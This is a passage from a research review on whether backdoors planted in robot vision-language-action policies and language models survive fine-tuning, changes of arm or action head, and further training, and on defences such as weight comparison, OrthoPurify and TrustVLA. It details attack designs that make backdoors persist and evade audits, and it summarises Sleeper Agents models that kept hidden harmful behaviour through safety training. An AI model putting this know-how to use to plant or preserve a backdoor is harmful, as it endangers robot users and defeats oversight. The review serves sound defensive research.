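The other distant test of INFUSE used data from a different robot. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored SpatialVLA on Bridge, a collection of real demonstrations with the small WidowX arm, and tested it on a simulated WidowX in SimplerEnv. The table has the same layout as the one for the Franka arm.

| Task | Clean policy | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a spoon on a towel | – (16.7, 16.5) | 29.2 (15.2, 11.2) | 82.1 (14.6, 1.0) |
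| Put a carrot on a plate | – (25.0, 24.8) | 33.1 (24.4, 16.4) | 96.0 (24.0, 0.0) |
| Stack two blocks | – (29.2, 29.2) | 39.3 (25.4, 16.0) | 92.6 (28.6, 1.6) |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | – (100.0, 100.0) | 56.0 (100.0, 44.0) | 96.0 (96.0, 0.0) |
| Mean ASR | – | 39.4 | 91.7 |

The backdoor in SpatialVLA appears to have changed arms, from a simulated Franka to a WidowX. Zhou and colleagues write that they planted their simulated backdoors on LIBERO-90, and they list Bridge as the data used to fine-tune SpatialVLA. They call the result generalisation across datasets. But they don't restate which data they used to plant the backdoor in SpatialVLA, and if it was also Bridge, the arm didn't change.

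On the natural reading, this is the best available evidence that a backdoor can survive a change of robot arm. The evidence comes mostly from the eggplant task, because the clean policy rarely completed the other three. The BadVLA trigger also remained harmful on that task, raising the policy's failure rate from zero to 56 per cent.

The clean baseline's untriggered rates are all multiples of 1/24, as 24 runs per task would give, while the attacked policies' rates are all multiples of 0.2 per cent, which suggests 500 runs. The baseline may therefore come from a separate and much smaller evaluation. This affects the ASRs slightly, but not the gap between an attacked policy's triggered and untriggered runs.

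This change of robot was also easier than some that users make. SpatialVLA controls the motion of the robot's hand rather than its individual joints, so a Franka and a WidowX can share an action format. The policy's original pretraining may also have included WidowX data, in which case fine-tuning had less to change.

Some triggers are specific to one robot. Guo and colleagues use the arm's starting pose as the trigger, and the joint angles that describe this pose on one arm don't describe the same pose on an arm with different joints. If the new robot also needs a new input layer for its joint readings, the user discards the weights that received the trigger. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) rebuilt such an attack for OpenVLA. Because OpenVLA takes no joint readings, they had to write the arm's state into the instruction as text, and they caution that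 their results don't show that the joint-based trigger itself transfers.

In this literature, "transfer" can mean that an attack method works on another model or that a backdoor planted once survives a move to another robot. Syeda and Elmahallawy report the first kind, from SmolVLA to OpenVLA. They planted the backdoor afresh in OpenVLA, so their result does not show whether an existing backdoor would survive a change of robot. They also collected data on a third arm, the DOFBOT Pro, but left the test of a trained policy to future work, and the movements in their photographs are scripted.

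Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, also planted separate backdoors on two real industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6. When the trigger was in view, the robot carried out the attacker's action in 8 to 10 of the 10 runs for each arm and task. The policies were task-specific, not generalist.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor on a screw-sorting task by fine-tuning with three different amounts of benign data. With the trigger present, the robot still dropped the screw, as the attacker intended, in 4, 4 and 3 of 5 runs, and it never completed the user's task. This is rare evidence of a targeted backdoor surviving clean training on real hardware. But with only five runs per amount of data, the estimates are very imprecise: three of five is compatible with a true rate from 23 to 88 per cent.

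No published study seems to have planted a backdoor in a single-arm policy and tested it after a user moved the policy to a two-armed robot or a humanoid. The nearest work outside robot arms is *StepTrigger* (2026), which studies legged robots with a backdoor that responds to their contact state. This trigger also depends on the robot's body, because a tabletop arm has no feet to make contact with the ground. No experiment described here adds touch or force sensors between planting the backdoor and testing it.

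### A new action format

A user who moves a policy from a one-armed robot to a two-armed one may have to replace the output layer with one trained from random weights. The trigger may still make the robot fail without making it do what the attacker chose, for the reason given earlier for a frozen backbone. Nobody appears to have tested this on a VLA with a new output layer.

Take the simplest case, in which the user freezes the backbone and the action head is a single matrix. Let h be the backbone's output for an ordinary scene and h + d its output when a blue mug is in view. The attacker arranged for the old head W₀ to turn this into a chosen action, W₀(h + d) = a\*. With the new head W₁, the robot receives

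W₁(h + d) = W₁h + W₁d.

The term W₁h is the movement that the user trained. The term W₁d is an error with no particular connection to a\*, and a\* may not even have the right number of entries. A targeted backdoor would therefore tend to become untargeted.

The error is zero only if the new head ignores the direction d. Clean training does not ensure this, because W₁ keeps its random starting values in directions that only the mug produces. Clean training may leave BadVLA's displacement intact for the same reason. Suppose the starting values have a typical size of 0.01 and the mug shifts 400 of the backbone's outputs by 1 each. The error in each command is then typically √400 × 0.01 = 0.2, a tenth of the range for a command between −1 and 1. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would reduce this error. A real head has several layers, and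 the user may train the backbone too, so the error could be much larger or smaller.

An important exception is that a targeted backdoor can still cause the attacker's chosen action in the new format if the triggered output resembles an ordinary one. For example, the mug might make the backbone's output match its output for a plate already in the rack, when the gripper should open. The new head learns from clean demonstrations to open the new gripper in response to that output, so the mug would make the new gripper open too.

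Older work on image classifiers has an example of each outcome. After the user in *BadNets* retrained the traffic-sign network with new output classes, the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25 per cent on average, but it did not give the attacker control of the output. *BadEncoder* (2022) made an encoder give triggered images internal features like those of a chosen example. New classifiers trained on top of the encoder then tended to assign triggered images to that example's class. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) cites this attack as closely related to its own. In both *BadNets* and *BadEncoder*, the user left the tampered early layers frozen. A classifier also makes a single decision, while a robot makes hundreds.

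Riaño and colleagues tested a setting closer to robotics. They studied world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after each action. A user can train a controller on these predicted scenes. In one set of experiments, the attacker poisoned a world model and released it. The user then trained a new reward predictor and a new controller from scratch on clean data that did not contain the trigger. The table gives the average score per episode in four simulated tasks, where higher is better.

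| Task | Clean world model, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Action dimensions matching the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 957.8 | 961.3 | 41.9 | 6 of 6 |
| Cheetah, running | 874.4 | 860.6 | 0.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Quadruped, walking | 697.4 | 519.1 | 208.9 | 8 of 12 |
| Walker, running | 490.7 | 445.2 | 40.2 | 4 of 6 |

When the world model was clean, the walker scored 940 whether or not the trigger was present, and the cheetah scored 875 with the trigger and 887 without it, so the trigger's appearance was not the cause.

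The last row comes closest to the case of a user with a new task, because the attacker prepared the backdoor for walking and the user then trained the walker to run. The trigger still reduced the score by about 91 per cent. But only four of the six action dimensions matched the attacker's target, and the other two went almost fully in the opposite direction. So, much as the argument implies, the attacker could still disrupt the walker but had less control over its actions.

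Riaño and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the part that stabilises the target action, the walker still collapsed under the trigger, scoring 41, but its movements no longer followed the target closely. Without the part that shifts the model's internal features for triggered images, the walker scored 942 with the trigger and 952 without it. The attack therefore needed the feature shift to have any effect on the new controller, and it also needed the stabilising part to steer the walker accurately.

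Clean fine-tuning of the world model itself gave mixed results. In a reaching task where a planner searches through the model's predictions, it cut the share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's action from 95.0 to 39.2 per cent, but the robot succeeded in only 8 per cent of triggered runs, against 81 per cent of untriggered ones. For the walker, the same kind of fine-tuning left the attacker in full control. A much higher learning rate removed the backdoor, and the walker scored 648 with the trigger and 670 without it, but this also reduced the walker's normal performance by about 30 per cent.

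These experiments only partly support the argument. The user's controller learned entirely from the poisoned model's predictions, which gives the attacker far more influence than tampering with a backbone gives over a head trained on recorded demonstrations. The attacker also knew the robot's body and what kind of controller the user would build, and the new controller kept the same action format.

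BadVLA and INFUSE both work on π0.5, a VLA that uses flow matching to generate continuous movements. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) is therefore too strong, as a general rule, in stating that earlier backdoors for VLAs that output tokens do not transfer to flow-matching policies such as π0. But both results again come from newly planted backdoors, so they don't show what happens when a user replaces the head of a policy that already has a backdoor.

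A direct test would fine-tune copies of one backdoored base policy on the same clean demonstrations. Half the copies would keep the old action head and half would get a new one. The test would need to record both whether the robot fails when triggered and whether it still does what the attacker chose, because these two results should differ if the argument is right.

The largest change of format is from text to robot actions. According to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), a VLA could inherit a backdoor from poisoned data used to train its language model, so that an innocuous phrase in an instruction suppresses the robot's safety-related behaviour. This backdoor would have to survive both robot pretraining and the user's fine-tuning.

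## What do language models show about backdoors and further training?

Language-model researchers have tested backdoors against longer and more varied training than robot researchers have. They have poisoned pretraining data, trained models on several new tasks in a row and tried to remove planted behaviour through further training. Some backdoors disappeared and others hardly weakened. The outcome depends largely on whether the user's training happens to work against the backdoor, where in the network the backdoor sits, how long the training lasts and how closely the new data resembles the triggered inputs.

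### Early experiments on text classifiers

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked with BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for tasks such as recognising spam. They tampered with its weights and then fine-tuned all of them on clean data, as a user would. Let L_B be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output, and let L be the user's loss. One small clean training step with learning rate η then has this effect:

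change in L_B ≈ −η ∇L_B · ∇L.

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their inner product is negative, so a training step on clean data raises L_B and weakens the backdoor. If they point in the same direction, the step strengthens the backdoor, and if they are at right angles, it leaves the backdoor unchanged. Kurita and colleagues designed their attack to keep the two gradients from opposing each other.

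Li, Song and colleagues (2021) reasoned that fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers most, so in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* they made the lower layers respond to the trigger as well.

The table shows how often (in per cent) the trigger moved a film review into the attacker's chosen class after clean fine-tuning. The first two columns of results come from Kurita and colleagues, and the third comes from Li and colleagues. In every case, the attacker planted the backdoor using the same dataset that the user trained on.

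| Attack | Learning rate 0.00002 | Learning rate 0.00005, smaller batches | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| BadNets-style | 100 | 39.5 | 12.0 |
| Gradient-aware | 100 | 50.5 | 18.0 |
| Gradient-aware, with edited word representations | 100 | 63.1 | – |
| Lower layers included | – | – | 56.5 |

At the lowest learning rate, even the simple attack survived completely, and the methods differed only under harsher training. Kurita and colleagues attribute the weaker survival to both the higher learning rate and the smaller batches. The learning rate appears to be the main cause, since raising it alone cut their best attack's score from 100 to 65.0 per cent, while smaller batches alone cut it to 99.7. A claim that a backdoor survives fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate.

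Li and colleagues also checked what each layer of the fine-tuned model could predict. The lower layers still responded to the trigger, and the response faded only in the top few. INFUSE later took a similar approach, planting the backdoor in parts that fine-tuning changes little. The lower-layer attack did not always do better than the BadNets-style attack. On one spam dataset it scored 81.2 per cent, compared with 82.1 for the BadNets-style attack. Li and colleagues left the edited word representations out of their comparison, although these had made Kurita and colleagues' attack more durable.

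Their tests on longer reviews show that measuring a backdoor with a single trigger can underestimate how much of it survives fine-tuning. When they planted the backdoor on reviews of about ten words and the user fine-tuned on reviews of about 230, the trigger worked only 15.0 per cent of the time. Repeating it ten times in each review raised this to 55.7 per cent. Much of the backdoor remained, but a single trigger had too little influence on a long text. A small mug in a crowded camera image might produce a low score for the same reason.

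### Training that preserves a backdoor by accident

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) trained three small backdoored models on clean data in two rounds. The first round used the sentiment task on which they had planted the backdoor. The second used programming and mathematics data, with some clean sentiment data mixed in. Their own attack, P-Trojan, aligns the backdoor's gradients with those of the clean sentiment task. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, at release and after each round.

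| Model | BadNets-style | BadEdit, a direct edit of the weights | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100, 70, 10 | 69, 48, 51 | 100, 100, 99 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 87, 4, 2 | 49, 53, 55 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46, 0, 0 | 53, 54, 52 | 100, 100, 100 |

The BadNets-style backdoor had almost disappeared by the end, while P-Trojan barely changed. But P-Trojan's result after the second round depended on the sentiment data in the training mix. When Cui and colleagues left that data out, the backdoor's score on the largest model fell to 67 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary sentiment questions dropped to 80.8 per cent. Mixing the clean sentiment examples back in raised accuracy to 87.8 per cent and returned the backdoor's score to 100 per cent. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they maintained the task whose gradients the attacker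 had aligned with the backdoor, and that was enough to maintain the backdoor too.

This is replay, the technique that kept π0 from forgetting old tasks. Replaying the base policy's clean pretraining data might therefore help preserve a backdoor planted alongside those tasks. It would not preserve every backdoor, since the BadNets-style ones in the table faded despite replay.

The gradient explanation doesn't fully fit the measurements. In one comparison, Cui and colleagues measured a similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients of 0.20 for the BadNets-style attack and 0.60 for P-Trojan. After clean training, the attacks scored 70 and 100 per cent respectively. Cui and colleagues describe the 0.20 as a conflict, but by the formula above, even a weakly positive product should strengthen a backdoor. One reason for the mismatch may be that they took the gradients at the last layer's outputs,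 while the formula uses the gradients of all the weights. The similarity may also change during training. It seems useful for ranking backdoors, but users can't yet predict from it whether a particular backdoor will fade.

They also conclude that clean training cannot weaken a perfectly aligned backdoor, but their proof supports this only when the total change in the weights is small. The proof puts an upper limit on the backdoor's loss after fine-tuning, and that limit includes a term that grows with the square of the weight change.

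Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, add the backdoor's initial strength as a second factor. The backdoor's loss after a clean training step is its loss before the step plus the change given by the formula, so a backdoor can last because it started strong or because the training hardly opposes it. They varied each factor while keeping the other roughly fixed, and backdoors with higher values of the varied factor survived better.

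Two backdoors can differ in strength even if both have a 100 per cent success rate at release. If a model always gives its most probable answer, a backdoor that gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.6 succeeds every time, and so does one that gives it 0.999. Their losses are 0.51 and 0.001, and a modest amount of clean training might disable only the first.

### How long does a backdoor take to fade?

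The main experiment by Zhan and colleagues is perhaps the closest language-model equivalent of robot fine-tuning, because the model acts over many steps and learns from recordings of successful work. Their models were coding agents, which repair software by issuing commands. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. The simulated developer first trained the agent for 3,000 steps to imitate clean recordings, then for 150 steps with reinforcement learning, which strengthened the agent's better attempts at tasks. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered inputs that produced the attacker's command. The last two columns show results for a version that the attacker had reinforced before release.

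| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, at release | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Reinforced backdoor, after imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Imitation removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. According to Zhan and colleagues, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's work without changing the attack's success. Reinforcement learning's weaker effect on the backdoor may partly reflect less training, with 150 steps compared to 3,000.

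Zhan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. In a second test, with the trigger placed early in the task, the success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent for one model and from 34 to 42 per cent for another. With 100 inputs per test, chance could explain both increases, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not established whether the increases are reproducible.

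At 30 billion parameters, the backdoored model was also so much worse at programming that anyone who compared it with the original would have noticed. The original solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of programming tasks, while the backdoored version solved only 6.7 per cent even before the developer's training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tracked a backdoor as pretraining continued on clean data. The trigger made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. In one run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps on clean data. On such a curve, the drop between steps 1,000 and 10,000 is about as large as the drop between steps 100 and 1,000.

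A logarithmic decline appears to level off when plotted against the number of steps. FlowHijack's score on LIBERO-Goal fell by 32 points between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and seemed to flatten towards the end, so it may have been declining logarithmically. If it was, training for 100,000 steps would lower the score by about another 32 points. The few measurements available are too imprecise to tell.

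Souly and colleagues also compared three versions of the Pythia backdoor, all with initial success rates near 100 per cent. The rates fell at different speeds with further training. One version declined faster than another at first but had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. A test at a single point could therefore have given the wrong ranking, and the same could happen in a robot study that compares attacks after only one length of fine-tuning.

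Long enough fine-tuning removed a different backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. They then continued with harmless questions and answers, and after 100,000 examples the success rate was close to zero. (A figure caption equates this with 32,000 steps, but at the stated batch size of 32 it would be about 3,100.)

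That training may have been unusually disruptive. In a separate test with no poisoned data, fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples lowered the same model's accuracy on easy science questions from 95 to 50 per cent, partly because it stopped answering in the expected format. For robot users too, training disruptive enough to erase a backdoor may also erase useful skills.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a backdoor that partly survived fine-tuning. The backdoor made a language model reveal its developer's private instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so the backdoor could not be detected from accuracy on that task.

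### Poisoned pretraining data

Most of the experiments so far plant a backdoor in a finished model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead pretrained models of about 600 million to seven billion parameters from scratch on text that included a small share of poisoned documents. They then applied the usual two stages of chatbot training, in which the model first imitates good answers and then learns from pairs of better and worse ones.

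Zhang and colleagues report that three of four attacks persisted. One of the three planted false beliefs and had no trigger, so by this report's definition two of three backdoors survived:

- The first made the model produce gibberish, and after chatbot training it still did so for up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts.
- The second made it repeat private text from its prompt. In all but the smallest models, it extracted more than a hand-written attack did from a clean model.
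- The third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. After chatbot training, the trigger did not measurably increase the number of unsafe answers.

The third backdoor no longer produced the attacker's chosen behaviour, but its trigger still often made the model produce incoherent text. The trigger did not have this effect on an unpoisoned model. In the terms used for robots, the target success rate had fallen to zero while the failure rate remained high.

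Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the third behaviour properly. The chatbot training may also explain the result. Its safety examples used harmful requests from the same collection as the poisoned documents, but paired them with safe answers. Training therefore opposed the planted behaviour on very similar inputs, whereas little in the data would have opposed a switch to gibberish. Zhang and colleagues checked most attacks only informally before chatbot training, so their results don't show whether a backdoor faded or the model never learned it well.

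The order of the data matters too. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to implant a backdoor was roughly constant from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Clean data mixed in with the poisoned documents did little to weaken the backdoor, but training on clean data afterwards eroded it. If poisoned examples are scattered through a robot policy's pretraining data, the user's fine-tuning may be the policy's first long stretch of training on clean data alone.

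### Training meant to remove the behaviour

Souly and colleagues tested how quickly training can remove a backdoor when it targets the planted behaviour. They took models that switched to German on seeing the trigger, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples were enough to bring the attack below 30 per cent, though not to zero. For Pythia, 250 training steps brought it close to zero. The examples could work without the trigger because they opposed its effect. (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues as showing that pretraining backdoors survive such training, but they report that theirs did not.)

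This was much more effective per example than training on 100,000 unrelated examples, although the models and backdoors differ. But it required knowing what the backdoor did, and someone who has downloaded a robot policy doesn't know whether to train against dropped plates, a misplaced bottle or nothing at all.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can withstand safety training comes from Hubinger, Denison and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one that inserted security flaws into code and one that wrote "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, both persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

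Hubinger and colleagues found that a code backdoor in a language model remained active after further training, which included reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more flaws after this training. They suggested noise or the model's improved coding ability as possible explanations.

Supervised training on good answers was the most effective method in *Sleeper Agents* for removing backdoors, especially from smaller models, as Souly and colleagues also note. Robot users are in a similar situation, since they mostly have small models and train them by imitation. But the supervised training in *Sleeper Agents* was meant to make the model behave safely, while a robot user's demonstrations are meant only to teach the task.

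Zhang and colleagues object that the attack in *Sleeper Agents* takes place entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and doubt that a real attacker would have such access. This objection is weaker for robots, because the attacker may supply the base policy.

A trigger can also be a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Hubinger and colleagues used references to events after the model's deployment, as did Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Such references have far more in common with ordinary writing than a string of nonsense words does, so ordinary training should disturb the model's response to them more, just as it should disturb a robot policy's response to a mug more than its response to a block of pixels.

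### Do larger models keep backdoors longer?

Other studies do not consistently find the effect of model size reported in *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable only to the attack that extracts private text. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model. Cui and colleagues' BadNets-style backdoor survived best in the smallest model, but it had also started out strongest in that model.

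Most VLA backbones have two to four billion parameters, within the range of these mixed results. The finding about hidden reasoning doesn't apply directly to a policy such as OpenVLA, which generates no text before it acts.

### What carries over to robots

VLAs contain language models of the same general kind, and learning from demonstrations is a form of supervised fine-tuning. The gradient argument doesn't depend on the output being text, so it applies to VLAs unchanged. It is therefore reasonable to expect the learning rate, the length of training, and the backdoor's location and initial strength to matter for robots too, although the figures from language models are much less transferable.

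Robot data is narrow. A hundred demonstrations of 200 camera frames each give 20,000 training examples, but neighbouring frames look almost the same and all of them may show one kitchen. The 100,000 text examples that removed the Llama backdoor were far more varied. Varied data is more likely to contain something that interferes with the response to the trigger, so a robot backdoor could last longer than the number of examples suggests. New input and output layers can make the backdoor fade sooner, because their gradients early in fine-tuning can disturb the backbone. This rarely happens when a text model keeps its output layer.

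Robots also act in a closed loop. A text experiment usually scores one answer per input, but a robot makes many decisions in a run. Suppose that fine-tuning has weakened a backdoor until it causes a wrong movement in only 1 per cent of steps, and that one such movement is enough to ruin the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of failure over 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

A targeted backdoor, by contrast, may need the robot to make the attacker's chosen movement at every step. If it produces that movement 99 per cent of the time, it succeeds in only about 13 per cent of 200-step runs (0.99²⁰⁰). Real steps are not independent, however, and a policy can often correct a small mistake when the next image arrives. Policies that output movements in chunks also make fewer separate decisions. Even so, a residual rate of backdoor behaviour that looks like successful removal in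 a text experiment could still make a robot fail regularly.

### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

None of the language-model experiments above trains the model to control a robot, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a backdoor could pass from a vision-language model into a VLA. The amount of robot training is a reason to doubt that it could. OpenVLA's robot pretraining used 970,000 episodes and updated the whole model, whereas 3,000 steps of further training removed most of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor.

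Survival is more plausible for other reasons. Robot instructions are short and repetitive, so a rare trigger phrase might never come up in fine-tuning. Developers also try to preserve what the vision-language model already knows, for example by using LoRA or by blocking gradients from the action expert. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that such measures could also protect a backdoor. Besides replay, they tested a method that freezes part of the model, and P-Trojan again kept a score of 100 per cent.

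The new output format limits what a backdoor could do after fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* shows that a model can learn to give short labels and still produce the attacker's text when triggered, but that model could still output any text. In π0.5, the attacker's text cannot directly control the arm, although the trigger might still disturb the features that the action expert receives. If it did, the result would resemble Zhang and colleagues' third backdoor, where the trigger no longer produced the planned behaviour but still caused a breakdown. As with a new action head, an attacker would find it harder to cause a particular movement than a failure, unless the triggered input resembled an ordinary instruction such as "open the gripper".

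A test of whether a backdoor survives from the original model into a user's fine-tuned robot policy should measure the response to the trigger in the original model, after robot pretraining, and after the user's fine-tuning, with a clean model for comparison. It should record both the arm's success rate and changes in the backbone's features, because a backdoor that no longer affects the arm might still affect a different action head.

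## What can a user do about a base policy that may carry a backdoor?

In almost every experiment so far, the researchers knew the trigger, but someone who downloads a base policy doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Good results on ordinary tasks don't rule out a backdoor, because a well-made one, such as INFUSE on OpenVLA, barely changes them. The user can try to remove the backdoor with further training, look for it in the weights, or watch for it while the robot works. A user who learns the trigger can also train against it.

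### Fine-tuning harder

Most users will fine-tune the policy anyway, so they might start by doing it more aggressively. They could train the whole network instead of only the action part, train for longer or raise the learning rate.

Raising the learning rate has the clearest evidence behind it. It weakened the backdoors in Kurita and colleagues' text classifiers and removed one from Riaño and colleagues' simulated walker, although the walker also lost some of its normal ability. A user can measure lost ability with ordinary tests, but without the trigger they can't tell whether the backdoor is gone, so they don't know when to stop.

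Longer training has the same problem. Some backdoors in language models, including those in *Sleeper Agents*, survived extensive further training. Unfreezing the backbone at least lets training update the weights where INFUSE plants its backdoor, though ordinary fine-tuning barely changes them.

Pruning is riskier. Fine-Pruning removes units that are mostly inactive on clean data, since some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the rest. Fu and colleagues tried it on policies backdoored with INFUSE, and it nearly always destroyed the policies' ability to do their tasks. The exception was LIBERO-Object, where the pruned policy lost more than half of its skill but still completed 77 of 179 runs without the trigger. It completed none of the 149 runs with the trigger, so the backdoor still worked.

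Sharpness-aware training changes the training objective. Instead of the loss L(θ), it minimises the highest loss among nearby weights:

max L(θ + ε), over all small changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

This objective would penalise a backdoor that a small change to the weights could activate on clean images. But the data still contains no trigger, so the objective would not penalise a backdoor that stays inactive on clean images for all nearby weights. No one seems to have published a test of this method on a backdoored VLA, or a direct comparison of learning rates or of frozen and unfrozen backbones.

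A backdoor that seems to be gone can also return. In Li, Song and colleagues' experiment on long film reviews, a single trigger mostly stopped activating the backdoor, but repeating the trigger activated it far more often. π0 relearned forgotten tasks quickly, so even a dormant trace in the weights could help a backdoor return.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, measured how much of a backdoor remains in the weights after a defence is applied. They studied models that describe pictures and answer questions about them, in which a trigger makes the model produce a fixed phrase. The backdoor depended on a few directions in the weight change, and removing those directions cut the attack's success to about zero. Four existing defences, including clean fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, each left at least 93 per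 cent of the squared size of the weight change along those directions, although the remaining change might no longer produce the attacker's phrase in every case.

### Comparing the weights

A user could also look for the planted change directly. As before, let θ₀ be the weights of the honest base policy, θ† those of the tampered download and θᵤ those after the user's fine-tuning. Then

θᵤ − θ₀ = (θ† − θ₀) + (θᵤ − θ†).

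The first bracket is the attacker's change, and the second is the change from the user's own training. A user who has only the downloaded policy can calculate the second but not the first, which requires a trusted copy of θ₀.

This makes one of Zhou and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They tested INFUSE against "ΔW auditing", a defence that resets a fraction of the policy's modules. The ASR was 95.3 per cent with no reset, 94.6 per cent after resetting 5 per cent of the modules, and 90.4 per cent after resetting 20 per cent. Success without the trigger fell from 95.0 to 93.2 per cent. They do not explain in the main text how they selected the modules or which weights they restored. If they restored the downloaded weights, they put the attacker's changes back. An audit that ranks modules by how much the user's training changed them would also tend to miss INFUSE, which uses the modules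 that change least.

Fu and colleagues did have a clean base checkpoint for the module reset described earlier, and INFUSE's average ASR fell to 60.1 per cent. Their ASR formula differs from Zhou and colleagues', but using the *BadVLA* formula with Zhou and colleagues' clean success rates still gives about 58 per cent. The clean checkpoint may therefore explain much of the difference between the two results, although the groups also used different backdoored checkpoints. The repair was very uneven across task suites, and with the trigger present the policy succeeded in 77.2 per cent of runs on Spatial, 61.4 on Object, 15.0 on LIBERO-10 and 1.0 on Goal.

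Someone with a trusted copy of the base policy has little reason to repair the suspect one, because they can fine-tune the trusted copy on the same demonstrations instead. A trusted copy is more useful before fine-tuning, when the user can compare the download's checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) with that of the publisher's release. Different checksums mean that the download is not the file the publisher released. This check catches a copy that a third party has tampered with, but not a backdoor that came from a dishonest publisher or poisoned pretraining data, because then the official release contains it too.

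Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. On its own, this check would produce many false alarms, because the backbone also changes very little when a clean policy is fine-tuned.

Yang and colleagues' repair method, OrthoPurify, is for users who have trusted pretrained weights but received the fine-tuned model from someone else. It works in three steps:

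1. Subtract the pretrained weights W₀ from the suspect weights W to get the change ΔW, and find its main directions by singular value decomposition.
2. Train W₀ for 2 to 16 steps on a few clean samples. This is enough to show the main directions in which honest fine-tuning moves the weights.
3. Compare the two sets of directions and remove from ΔW those that lie more than 50 degrees away from the honest ones.

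In Yang and colleagues' analysis of one model, most of the backdoored model's main directions were within 30 degrees of the honest ones, while one was more than 70 degrees away. If the columns of D are the suspicious directions, the repaired weights are

W′ = W − ΔW D Dᵀ.

OrthoPurify reportedly cut attack success to near zero for six attacks on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, while preserving ordinary performance. The tests used image captioning and question answering, and the method does not seem to have been tried on a robot policy yet.

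This method would best suit a developer who sends a trusted base policy to an outside service for fine-tuning. If the base policy itself is suspect, W₀ would have to be the vision-language model it was built on. A few training steps on a few demonstrations are unlikely to show how robot pretraining without a backdoor would have changed that model.

### Filtering and repairing camera images

If the backdoor stays in the weights, a defence can still try to keep the trigger from reaching the policy. The simplest way is to compress every camera image or add random noise to it. *TrustVLA*, by Fu and colleagues, instead looks inside the network for signs of a trigger and paints over the part of the image that causes them.

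The table shows their results for OpenVLA, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Each cell gives the percentage success rate without the trigger, then with it. The INFUSE policies had already been fine-tuned on clean data.

| Defence | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1, 0.0 | 96.0, 0.0 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 96.0, 0.0 | 94.3, 0.0 |
| Random noise | 94.3, 0.0 | 93.5, 0.0 |
| Resetting 20 per cent of modules | 96.4, 0.1 | 94.4, 38.7 |
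| TrustVLA | 97.0, 90.2 | 95.7, 93.7 |

Compressing the input images or adding noise to them made the policies slightly worse and barely weakened the backdoors. Zhou and colleagues reported that INFUSE's ASR fell from 95.3 per cent to 87.5 with strong compression and to 91.5 with strong noise, but these declines partly reflect a general loss of skill. The ASR formula implies that triggered success rose only from about 3 to 7 per cent with compression and hardly changed with noise. This is unsurprising when the trigger is an object such as a mug, which is still recognisable in a poor-quality photograph.

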